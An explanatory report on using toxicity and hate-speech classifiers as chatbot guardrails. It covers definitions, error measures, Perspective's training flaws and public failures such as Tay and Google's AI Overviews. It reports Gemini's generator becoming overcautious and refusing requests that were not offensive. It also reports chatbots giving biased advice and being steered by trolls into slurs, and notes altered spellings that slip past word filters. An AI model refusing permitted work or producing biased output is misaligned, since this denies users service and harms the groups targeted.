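# Toxicity and hate-speech classifiers as guardrails against biased chatbot output

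## Background: chatbots, content filters and the meanings of bias

A content classifier is a program that reads a text and returns a score or a label, such as "toxic" or "hate". Publishers have long used classifiers to sort readers' comments, and companies now also run them on the output of chatbots. A chatbot answers typed messages in ordinary language, using a large language model, a system that learns to write from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes how these models also pick up stereotypes and derogatory language from that text.

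The classifier is meant to catch a racist or sexist reply before the user sees it. Whether it can depends a good deal on what counts as racist or sexist, because detecting hostile words is a different task from detecting unfair advice given in friendly words.

### One message, start to finish

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. The bank is the deployer, the company or public body that offers the chatbot to users, though it may well rent the model from somebody else. When a customer types a question, an input check runs a classifier over it, and a question that fails never reaches the model. If the question passes, the model writes a reply, and an output check runs a classifier over the reply before the customer sees anything. Both checks are guardrails, which are checks outside the chatbot's own model that can block or replace a user's message or the chatbot's reply.

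Working systems follow this outline closely. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, includes a component named Guard that sits between user and model, with separate filters for input and output. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes the same two checks and offers a choice of when to run the input check. It can finish before the model starts, which makes the user wait briefly, or run alongside the model, which avoids the wait but sometimes wastes the model's work. The timing of the output check is less flexible because it needs a reply to check.

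The classifier typically returns a score, and the deployer sets the threshold above which the system blocks a reply. The deployer also decides what happens next. The simplest option is a fixed refusal message. PLLuM's Guard can do that, or it can send the model an internal "repair prompt", check the new answer and pass on the corrected version. A guardrail can also edit the reply by cutting or replacing the offending words, which works for slurs but does little when the problem is the claim a sentence makes.

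The last option is to hold the reply for a person to review. OpenAI's guide recommends human approval mainly for sensitive actions, such as cancelling an order, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity and Bias Detection* warns that human review may not keep up with high volumes or live conversation. Review seems more practical for a drafted letter than for every doubtful line of a chat while the customer waits.

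Many of these tools do nothing until the deployer sets them up. *Beyond Training* (2026), an overview of controls that work while a model is running, lists Google's advice to use its Gemini model as a moderation classifier, which the customer has to call, and OpenAI's guardrail toolkit, for which the customer has to write the rules. An outsider therefore learns little from a deployer's statement that it uses a toxicity filter. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that deployers specify whether they filter prompts, replies or both, which categories of harm they have switched on, what the blocking threshold is, and what the user gets when a text fails the filter.

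Unlike a guardrail, training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so it can shift every reply the model gives. With a guardrail, a reply that scores below the threshold reaches the user unchanged.

Many deployers can't make a model safer by training it further. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an account of classifiers built at IBM, explains that training is expensive and that some customers can reach a model only through its developer's interface. It also reports that adapting a model to a new task tends to weaken its existing safety behaviour, which is a reason to keep the check separate. The IBM classifiers learn from labelled examples and have around 30 million parameters, compared with billions in a language model, so running one on every message takes very little computation. Other developers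 use a guard model, a language model trained to classify the content of chatbot messages, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma.

### What the classifier might be looking for

Gallegos and colleagues sort the social biases of language systems into nine kinds of harm. Two of them, derogatory language and toxicity, concern hostile wording, but the other seven can all occur in polite text. In one of their examples, a system answers "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that", which is polite but treats autism as a misfortune.

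Most filters started from the term *toxicity*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* explains the best-known version. Perspective, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that somebody would probably leave the discussion. The comment doesn't have to involve race or sex, so an insult to a cyclist counts, and Perspective scores attacks on identity separately. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but much research relies on its scores. Gallegos and colleagues use the same word for offensive language against a social group, so two teams can both report "toxicity" and be counting different things. It is clearer to keep the word for rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion, whoever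 it is aimed at.

*Hate speech* is an attack on people, or a denial of their humanity, because of a protected trait such as race, sex or religion. However, international human rights law has no universal definition, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's own working definition includes "pejorative or discriminatory language" as well as attacks, and the Council of Europe goes further and includes expression that justifies discrimination. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, defines it more narrowly, as abuse directed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to it. A calm paragraph on why firms shouldn't promote mothers easily fits the Council of Europe's wording, but is at best a borderline case under the HateCheck definition.

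*Open abuse* is text whose hostility shows in its words, through slurs, insults or threats. The idea comes from *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which sorts abusive language by whether it targets an individual or a group and whether it is explicit or implicit. These two distinctions are independent, so open abuse and hate speech overlap but are not the same. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as an explicit example. The sentence is toxic and openly abusive, but it mentions no protected trait. HateCheck includes the reverse case, a statement that some group belongs in a zoo, which is plainly hateful but contains no slur, swear word or threat.

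An *implied stereotype* is a demeaning or limiting generalisation about a group that a text conveys or endorses without hostile words. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who says "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The words are mild, but most listeners will take the sentence to imply that women are less qualified. Sap and colleagues therefore asked their annotators separately whether a social media post could offend anyone and what it implied about a group. However, annotators reached the question about groups only after marking a post as possibly offensive, so the annotations would have missed stereotypes in posts that nobody marked that way.

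Researchers also disagree about whether a flattering generalisation counts as a stereotype. Gallegos and colleagues define a stereotype as a negative generalisation. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) requires only a social category and beliefs and expectations about how its members behave and what they are like, so a compliment can qualify. The broader definition seems better for chatbots, because they are polite nearly all the time.

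IBM's researchers built separate detectors for explicit hate, implicit hate and stigma, evidently because they concluded that one detector couldn't cover all three. Their example of stigma is a person who didn't want to hire a babysitter because of her facial scars.

*Unequal treatment* means systematically different replies to, or about, different groups, and only comparing many replies can reveal it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI of its own models, gives a hypothetical example in which Mary and John send the same question and the chatbot steers Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. One such pair of replies doesn't establish bias, because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run even when the question stays the same, and John might get nursing on another try. Eloundou and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison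 over many replies and measure bias as the rate of conventional stereotypes minus the rate of reversed ones.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates representational harm, where a text depicts people in a demeaning or unfair way because of their identity, from allocational harm, where people get unequal shares of resources or opportunities. It adds a category for systems that work less well for some groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses much the same division. A classifier that reads one reply at a time can look for a demeaning depiction because it is in the text, but unequal shares only become visible when replies are compared. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), four language models advised otherwise identical job candidates with male or female names, and all four recommended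 higher salary targets to the men, although none of those figures would be offensive on its own.

### Five sample cases

The definitions are easier to keep apart with some short texts to try them on.

| Case | Text | Definitions it meets |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Get lost, you stupid f*g." | Toxicity, hate speech, open abuse |
| B | "Women are naturally suited to care work, so nursing could be a wonderful choice for your daughter." | Implied stereotype |
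| C | "I'm a gay man and I've just moved to Leeds." | None |
| D | "Some people say immigrants are lazy. That is a stereotype, and it's wrong." | None |
| E | Anna and Peter each tell the chatbot that they like biology and ask about careers. It suggests nursing to Anna and medicine to Peter. | Unequal treatment, if the difference recurs over many replies |

Everybody wants a filter to stop insults like the one in case A. The asterisk wouldn't fool a person, but it would get the insult past a simple list of banned words, so Röttger and colleagues included several tests with altered spellings.

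The problem in Case B is the word "naturally", which presents a social pattern as a fixed trait of women. The text contains no insult or threat, and the parent who receives it may be pleased. Someone could argue that it is "discriminatory language" in the UN's sense, but few would call it an attack.

Cases C and D, the gay man's remark about moving house and the rejection of a stereotype about immigrants, are harmless, and a good filter flags neither. They are in the table because each contains something that also appears in hateful text. HateCheck includes tests for neutral statements that name a protected group, like C, and for denunciations that quote hate, like D. The denunciation tests came partly from interviews with staff of campaign groups, several of whom complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to object to it. Philosophers distinguish between using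 words and mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies that distinction to this problem.

In case E, the suggestions of nursing for Anna and medicine for Peter are both sensible for someone who likes biology. Neither reply makes any statement about women or men, whereas the care-work reply in case B states a generalisation. But if the chatbot repeatedly divides its suggestions this way between users with women's and men's names, it is acting on a generalisation even though it never states one.

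### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless text that it flags, and a miss is a harmful text that it lets through. Researchers report these errors using several measures, which can make the same counts look rather different.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed a filter in front of a small language model and sent it 970 test prompts, 720 harmful and 250 harmless. The prompts test safety in general, not racism or sexism in particular, but precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way. With the filter checking every prompt, the system answered 17 harmful prompts and turned away 27 harmless ones. A tiered version, which sent 79 of the 970 prompts on to a further check of the model's reply, answered 40 harmful prompts and turned away 10 harmless ones. The figures below are calculated from these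 counts, with any unanswered prompt treated as "stopped".

| Measure | Formula | Input filter | Tiered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all harmful texts | 17/720 = 2.4% | 40/720 = 5.6% |
| Recall | harmful texts stopped ÷ all harmful texts | 703/720 = 97.6% | 680/720 = 94.4% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all harmless texts | 27/250 = 10.8% | 10/250 = 4.0% |
| Precision | harmful texts stopped ÷ all texts stopped | 703/730 = 96.3% | 680/690 = 98.6% |
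| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.970 | 0.965 |

Recall is 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is how often the system is right when it stops something. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is convenient for ranking classifiers but not much use for choosing one. The two filters here have almost the same F1, but one turns away nearly three times as many harmless prompts and the other lets through more than twice as many harmful ones, so a bank and a children's charity might well choose differently.

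These figures also describe the whole system. Without any filter, the model already left 193 of the 720 harmful prompts unanswered, so the 703 can't all be attributed to the filter.

Precision, the share of blocked texts that are actually harmful, depends on how common harmful text is. Three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, and precision was 96%. If only 100 in 10,000 texts were harmful and the input filter kept the same error rates, it would stop about 98 of them, along with about 1,070 of the 9,900 harmless texts, and precision would drop to roughly 8%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the harmless test prompts came from the XSTest benchmark, where they were written to look dangerous, and everyday messages should trigger the filter less often.

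All of these measures also depend on who decided which texts were harmful. If the people who built a test set labeled only open abuse as harmful, the polite reply about women and care work counts as harmless, and a classifier that lets it through is scored as correct.

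## Why companies want to keep racist and sexist text out of chatbots

Several chatbots have failed in public over the past decade. In most cases, one screenshot was enough to show what had gone wrong, which helps explain why deployers want a filter that catches individual offensive replies.

### Five public failures

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours trolls got it to produce racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and Microsoft took it offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for tweets that "do not represent who we are or what we stand for". The incident also left Microsoft without the product, which Lee said would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users.

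A similar failure had greater consequences for Scatter Lab, a South Korean startup. Its chatbot Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, was presented as a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. Users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. On January 11, 2021, the company apologised and suspended the service, as Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. It also decided to scrap the chatbot's database and the model behind it, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

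In April 2021 the country's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* lists eight violations of data protection law as the grounds for the fine, none of them for hate speech. The company had illegally used people's private chat messages to train the model. Media reports about the chatbot prompted the investigation, so the offensive replies probably helped expose the privacy breach. A filter on those replies would not have prevented the breach. A class action over the same data reached judgment in June 2025 and is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

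In February 2024, the image generator in Google's Gemini app produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google paused all images of people about three weeks after the generator launched. Raghavan (2024) apologised on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and called some of the images "inaccurate or even offensive".

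In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised.

The case from August 2026 is the most awkward for anyone who relies on a filter. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise that an AI wrote the answer (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). On August 20, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that when they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe.

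Other people then tried other nationalities. In *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, Hajdari (2026) recounted that a search about a Briton produced the suggestion of a cup of tea, one about an Italian produced a remark about "charm" and "animated conversation", and one about an Algerian produced police numbers. There were exceptions, such as a search about a Haitian, which produced the reply that a person's origin makes no difference. Google agreed on August 20 that the results were "not what they should be", and by August 26 the same searches produced generic replies or a request for more context.

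Any of the safety advice could have appeared in a police leaflet. It caused a scandal because people compared the answers. A filter for open abuse could plausibly have caught Tay's slurs and much of what Grok posted, but it would have been unlikely to flag advice to lock the door.

### What deployers write about the risk

Companies seldom publish their reasons for adding a filter, but the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for questions about public services, did. In a decision record titled *Output guardrails* (July 9, 2024), the team explained that red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) had exposed "a number of problematic scenarios". The team didn't believe it could fix these by rewording the model's instructions, so it decided to check each answer after the model had written it. The record doesn't list the scenarios, so it doesn't show that the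 chatbot had written anything racist or sexist.

The team considered three designs: a separate language model call for each check, one call that combined all the checks, and a custom model trained on example questions and answers. The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had good accuracy in tests, cost less, ran faster and could be ready for the start of a live pilot. The team noted that one complicated prompt would be harder to inspect and more likely to fail.

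According to the record, the team also planned to watch the rate of false alarms, since these would restrict what the chatbot could do. Misses would let inappropriate messages through, but the team judged this "acceptable in a closed pilot". That is a reasonable view, because a small pilot exposes few people to a bad answer. A bad answer in a closed pilot is also less likely to reach a newspaper, and the record doesn't show which consideration mattered more to the team.

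Large American companies must describe their main risks to investors every year. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 share index named AI as a material risk in their filings, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational risk was the most common concern, at 38%. By December 2025, the share naming AI as a risk had reached 83%, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* reported that the retailer Target, which had newly disclosed AI as a risk, wrote that generative AI "presents emerging ethical issues".

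These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so adding one has little downside. "Reputational risk" is also a broad category. The largest group within it, 45 companies, worried that AI projects would fail to deliver what they had promised, and another 24 worried about privacy. Only 42 companies, about 8% of the index, mentioned mistakes by customer-facing AI. That count combines inappropriate replies with plain errors and service breakdowns, so it doesn't show how many boards have thought about racist or sexist output in particular.

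Brian Campbell, who leads The Conference Board's governance centre, said that one lapse, such as an unsafe output or a biased decision, "can spread rapidly" and bring customer backlash, investor scepticism and attention from regulators.

### Avoiding embarrassment and avoiding harm

That fear gives a company deploying a chatbot a reason to care much more about some kinds of bias than others. Suppose a careers service's chatbot insults one user with a racial slur. In the same year, it suggests slightly lower salary targets to ten thousand women than to equally qualified men, as in the salary experiment described earlier.

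A slur from the chatbot could be in the news by the evening. Biased salary advice may never produce a complaint, because no woman knows what the chatbot told a man. If only one woman in ten earned $1,000 a year less as a result, the women would lose a total of $1 million a year, while the careers service would lose nothing.

A company that cared only about its reputation would focus on preventing slurs. A toxicity classifier suits that aim very well because it rates a reply much as a stranger would when looking at a screenshot of it.

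Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* builds on the philosopher Deborah Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they see it that way. If advising women to ask for less pay treats their work as worth less, on this view the chatbot's advice wrongs even women who were happy with it.

How angry the public would be if it found out is a separate question. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on this. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first round of screening rated them lower than men. Some were told that a human resources specialist had done the rating, and others that an algorithm had.

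In the main comparison, with 770 participants, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. Participants saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the gap. Knowing about the technology didn't make people angrier. Among Norwegian technology workers, the gap was larger for those who claimed to know more about AI.

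A company with a biased chatbot might find this reassuring, but it probably shouldn't. An average of 61 out of 100 is still a lot of anger. And when Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company, the advantage of using an algorithm disappeared:

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm screened applicants | Person screened applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before participants learned of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
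| After they learned of it | 65 | 60 |

Participants disliked the company's use of a screening algorithm even before it discriminated. The discrimination then added less outrage than when humans did the screening, but the final difference between the two companies wasn't statistically significant. In another study, participants who judged two companies side by side blamed the one with the algorithm slightly less (54 versus 60). They also gave it less credit when the algorithm improved the balance between men and women, which slightly weakens the reputational reward for fairness.

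The company's existing reputation also mattered. When participants read that the algorithm's programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, outrage at the algorithm was about as high as outrage at a person.

How far these results apply to chatbots is unclear, since all the stories were about hiring and a chatbot seems more like a person than a screening program does. In one of the eight studies, participants attributed more prejudice to the algorithm when the researchers described it as having humanlike tastes and opinions, but they were no more outraged.

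The more serious limitation is that the researchers told every participant about the discrimination. In the main story, an external audit had uncovered it, but chatbot users get no such audit. The experiments therefore suggest that people mind quiet discrimination by a machine once they learn of it, and that if a company escapes criticism, the main reason is probably that nobody has made the comparison. The AI Overviews case fits this quite well, since each answer was mild and people were angry as soon as they saw two of them together.

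Reputation is still a useful motive, because a company that screens out slurs only to protect its brand also protects its users from them. Many embarrassing replies are also harmful, and a homophobic insult from Lee Luda could hurt the user who received it whether or not it made the news. Public embarrassment can also lead to changes quickly. Google changed its AI Overviews within a week of the first press reports, whereas the South Korean regulator took more than three months to fine Scatter Lab and the class action took more than four years to reach judgment.

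A company can end a scandal by changing its answers to the searches in the news, while the model keeps the association that produced them and can still show it in other answers. The French technology outlet Next asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude similar questions, and Hajdari reported that all three were more favourable towards Western nationalities than towards several African ones, though to different degrees. All three also presented Romani people as dangerous. Most of the public anger, however, was about Google.

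### The cost of overcorrecting

Companies also need to avoid blocking too much, as Gemini's image generator showed. Google wanted the tool to show a wide range of people, which makes sense for a request such as "a doctor". But its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", according to Raghavan's explanation in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The model also became far more cautious over time and refused requests that weren't offensive.

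The first fault produced the Viking images and the second produced refusals, and both embarrassed Google. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines and more red-teaming.

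Google blamed the way it had tuned the model, and Raghavan's account doesn't mention a separate classifier. But a classifier with a very low threshold would fail in a similar way to the over-cautious model. If a bank's chatbot blocks a customer for mentioning that he is gay, a screenshot of the exchange could also embarrass the bank. Stricter filtering therefore lowers the risk of one scandal but raises the risk of another, and the balance depends on where the deployer sets the threshold.

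False alarms probably still do most companies less harm than missed toxic text. A refusal is usually a bland sentence, and the user may put it down to a technical fault. Gemini's refusals became news partly because people could ask for the same picture with a different race and compare the results. People exposed AI Overviews the same way two years later.

### Discrimination law and federal contracts

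Discrimination law covers some offensive wording, but it is mostly about how an organisation treats people, so a filter that removes slurs gives limited protection against a lawsuit. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. One kind of claim under it requires proof of intent. Another, known as disparate impact, concerns practices that put a group at a disadvantage without sufficient business justification, whatever the employer intended. An employer whose chatbot ranked women's applications below men's could face a disparate impact claim even if none of the chatbot's replies contained offensive language.

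Ordinary people seem more willing to excuse a company when a machine is at fault. In the last of the eight outrage studies, participants rated a company's liability for intentional discrimination at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm did the screening and 67 when a person did. All the participants in that study were men, and their opinions are a poor guide to what a court would decide. Companies themselves are uncertain about the law. The Conference Board counted 41 companies that cited changing regulation as an AI risk and six that raised broader legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

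Since 2025 American companies have also faced official pressure in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids models to manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites as one reason a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images, evidently Gemini.

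The order covers only what the government buys, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI on the private market. It doesn't require anyone to tolerate racist output, and its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, so a filter that blocks slurs is unlikely to violate it. The definition also includes suppressing factual information about race or sex, so a filter that blocked accurate but unwelcome statistics on those subjects might well violate it. Developers may build in ideological judgments that users ask for or can readily find out about, so disclosure is one way to comply. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor hasn't complied, the vendor pays to remove the system.

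The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in a memorandum dated December 11, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires the two principles in new contracts for language models and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must also give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

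Some of the instructions let federal agencies learn much more about a chatbot's filters than ordinary users can. An agency that wants more than the minimum information can ask a vendor which types of output it restricts through content moderation and safety filters, and ask a reseller whether it has added its own classifiers. It can also request the results of bias tests, such as those that compare a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics.

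The order remains in force. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the principles to its purchasing staff in May. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20, 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders template contract wording and a memo stating that compliance is mandatory. Pentagon departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The budget office's memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless extended, but the order has no end date.

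A vendor that sells one chatbot to federal agencies, banks and the general public now has to consider all of these critics. Its safest choice is probably a filter that blocks slurs and threats, which hardly anybody defends, but allows disputed generalisations about women or immigrants.

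## How a classifier learns what is offensive, and whose harmless speech it flags

Many deployers never write down what their filter should block as a slur or threat. They use a ready-made classifier, which learned what counts as an insult from paid workers who judged thousands of other people's comments.

The best-documented example is Perspective, a scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 for comment sections. AI developers later used it to remove toxic text from training data. In *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, a 2023 Tech Brew interview, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to measure how toxic their models' output was.

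### From comments to a score

In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews, documentation and published code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built the service. Jigsaw started with messages, including discussions between Wikipedia editors, and paid people to label them through Crowdflower, a site for small online tasks. The workers first took a test on comments with known answers. At least ten of them then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". They also noted whether it contained profanity, sexual content, an insult, a threat or an attack on identity. Jigsaw merged the ratings into a single label.

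The labels didn't quite match Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. The workers' instructions accepted either, and also covered any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Friendly swearing, for example, is rude but doesn't make people leave, so it isn't toxic by the public definition, but a worker who followed the instructions could mark it as toxic.

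In principle, the looser wording also let workers mark politely worded prejudice as toxic if they expected it to drive people away. Outsiders can't check how many did, because Jigsaw published only part of its labelling scheme and nothing about who the workers were. The assumption that toxicity drives people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed the toxic posts from their feeds.

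Training begins once workers have labelled the comments. Software turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. A neural network, a program with many adjustable settings, takes in these lists and produces a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are close to random. The training software compares each score with the workers' label, changes the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection. By the end, some words and combinations of words raise the score and others lower it. Nobody writes a rule about slurs. The software adjusts the network only to match the labels, which don't include the workers' reasons for objecting to a comment.

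Labels can also come from work unrelated to AI. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments dating back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions, and Jigsaw trained a second set of models on them, including one that predicts whether a moderator would reject a comment. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators had rejected most of those comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and would have used finer categories if they had known what the tags were for.

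### Why 0.8 is not an 80% chance of harm

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a toxicity score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" is supposed to mean that 8 out of 10 people would consider it toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* similarly explains that if 7 of 10 raters label a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that a reader will find it toxic.

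The score therefore predicts readers' opinions. As Rieder and Skop note, it doesn't measure how severe a comment is, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. It also doesn't estimate the chance that someone will suffer harm.

The score is unreliable even as a prediction of people's opinions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike almost any real conversation. The meaning of a score therefore depends, like precision, on how common toxic text is. If 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the balanced set are toxic, then on a service where 1% of messages are toxic, only about 4% of the messages scoring 0.8 would be toxic.

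Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked six general-purpose language models to flag harmful texts, and all six were more confident than their accuracy justified. A simple correction made the confidence figures between 2.8 and 6 times more accurate, but it didn't change any decisions about what to flag.

### Judging a text without its speaker

Perspective receives only a piece of text, with no information about who wrote it, whom it is about or what came before. The Crowdflower workers didn't have this information either, so the network couldn't learn how context changes meaning. Rieder and Skop note that a system could use the surrounding conversation, other users' votes or the author's past comments.

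There were decent reasons to leave out the speaker, target and conversation. A service that needs only a short text works on any website, can answer in a tenth of a second and collects less information about people. Hartmann and colleagues want a successor that takes this context into account, but they concede that it would have to hold more personal data, often about people who are already vulnerable.

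A classifier gives the same words the same score whoever writes them, even though "queer" can be an insult from a stranger and a plain description from the organiser of a queer book club. Context can also make a text look worse. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* reports that annotators judged more texts toxic when they could see it.

A chatbot's deployer can supply some of this context more easily than a newspaper can, because it already has the whole conversation, though it seldom knows who the user is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words of English, and the published documentation doesn't mention this limit. The limit matters more for chatbots than for comment sections. A slur in the third paragraph of a long reply wouldn't affect the score unless the deployer split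 the reply and scored each piece.

Jigsaw itself advised against fully automatic moderation because such models "will always make some mistakes". That advice applies to a guardrail that blocks a reply with no human involved.

### Silent retraining and the end of the service

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen critique it, and 83 treat it mainly as a system to test. The remaining 140 use it as a measuring instrument, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Any error in its scores therefore affected the published findings. Some developers used it both to filter a model's training data and to grade the resulting model.

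The classifier didn't work well for every task. When researchers used it to find political incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, its F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

Jigsaw also retrained its Perspective model from time to time without notice. Retraining was sensible because slurs and coded language change, but users couldn't stay on an old version and had no full record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

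A company that tested its chatbot before and after such an update could have reported a large improvement without changing anything. If a deployer kept its threshold fixed, the same setting could suddenly start to block different replies.

Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat earlier measurements made with it. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets so that some comparisons remain possible.

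Hartmann and colleagues consider the replacements for Perspective flawed too. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. The model name for OpenAI's moderation service always points to the latest version, so the service can change in the same way Perspective did. In fairness to Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues add that its faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that tools nobody can inspect may be worse.

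### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw were among the first to document the best-known fault, high toxicity scores for harmless statements that mention certain identities. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), they found that early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They looked for the cause in the 127,820 Wikipedia comments the classifier had learned from. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. "Queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim" were also more common in toxic comments, while "heterosexual" was slightly less common in them.

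In a sample from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share held for the training comments, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3% ÷ 0.5%). A program that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic, using no other information, would therefore be right more often than not.

The training data had so few harmless uses of "gay" that associating the word with toxicity added little to the network's error, although the network could in theory have learned to tell an insult from a description. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which made the network more likely to flag short harmless sentences.

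Case C from the table of examples, "I'm a gay man and I've just moved to Leeds", fits this pattern closely. It is short and contains "gay", so a classifier with the same gaps in its training could easily flag it. The classifier probably wouldn't flag the same sentence with "tall" in place of "gay".

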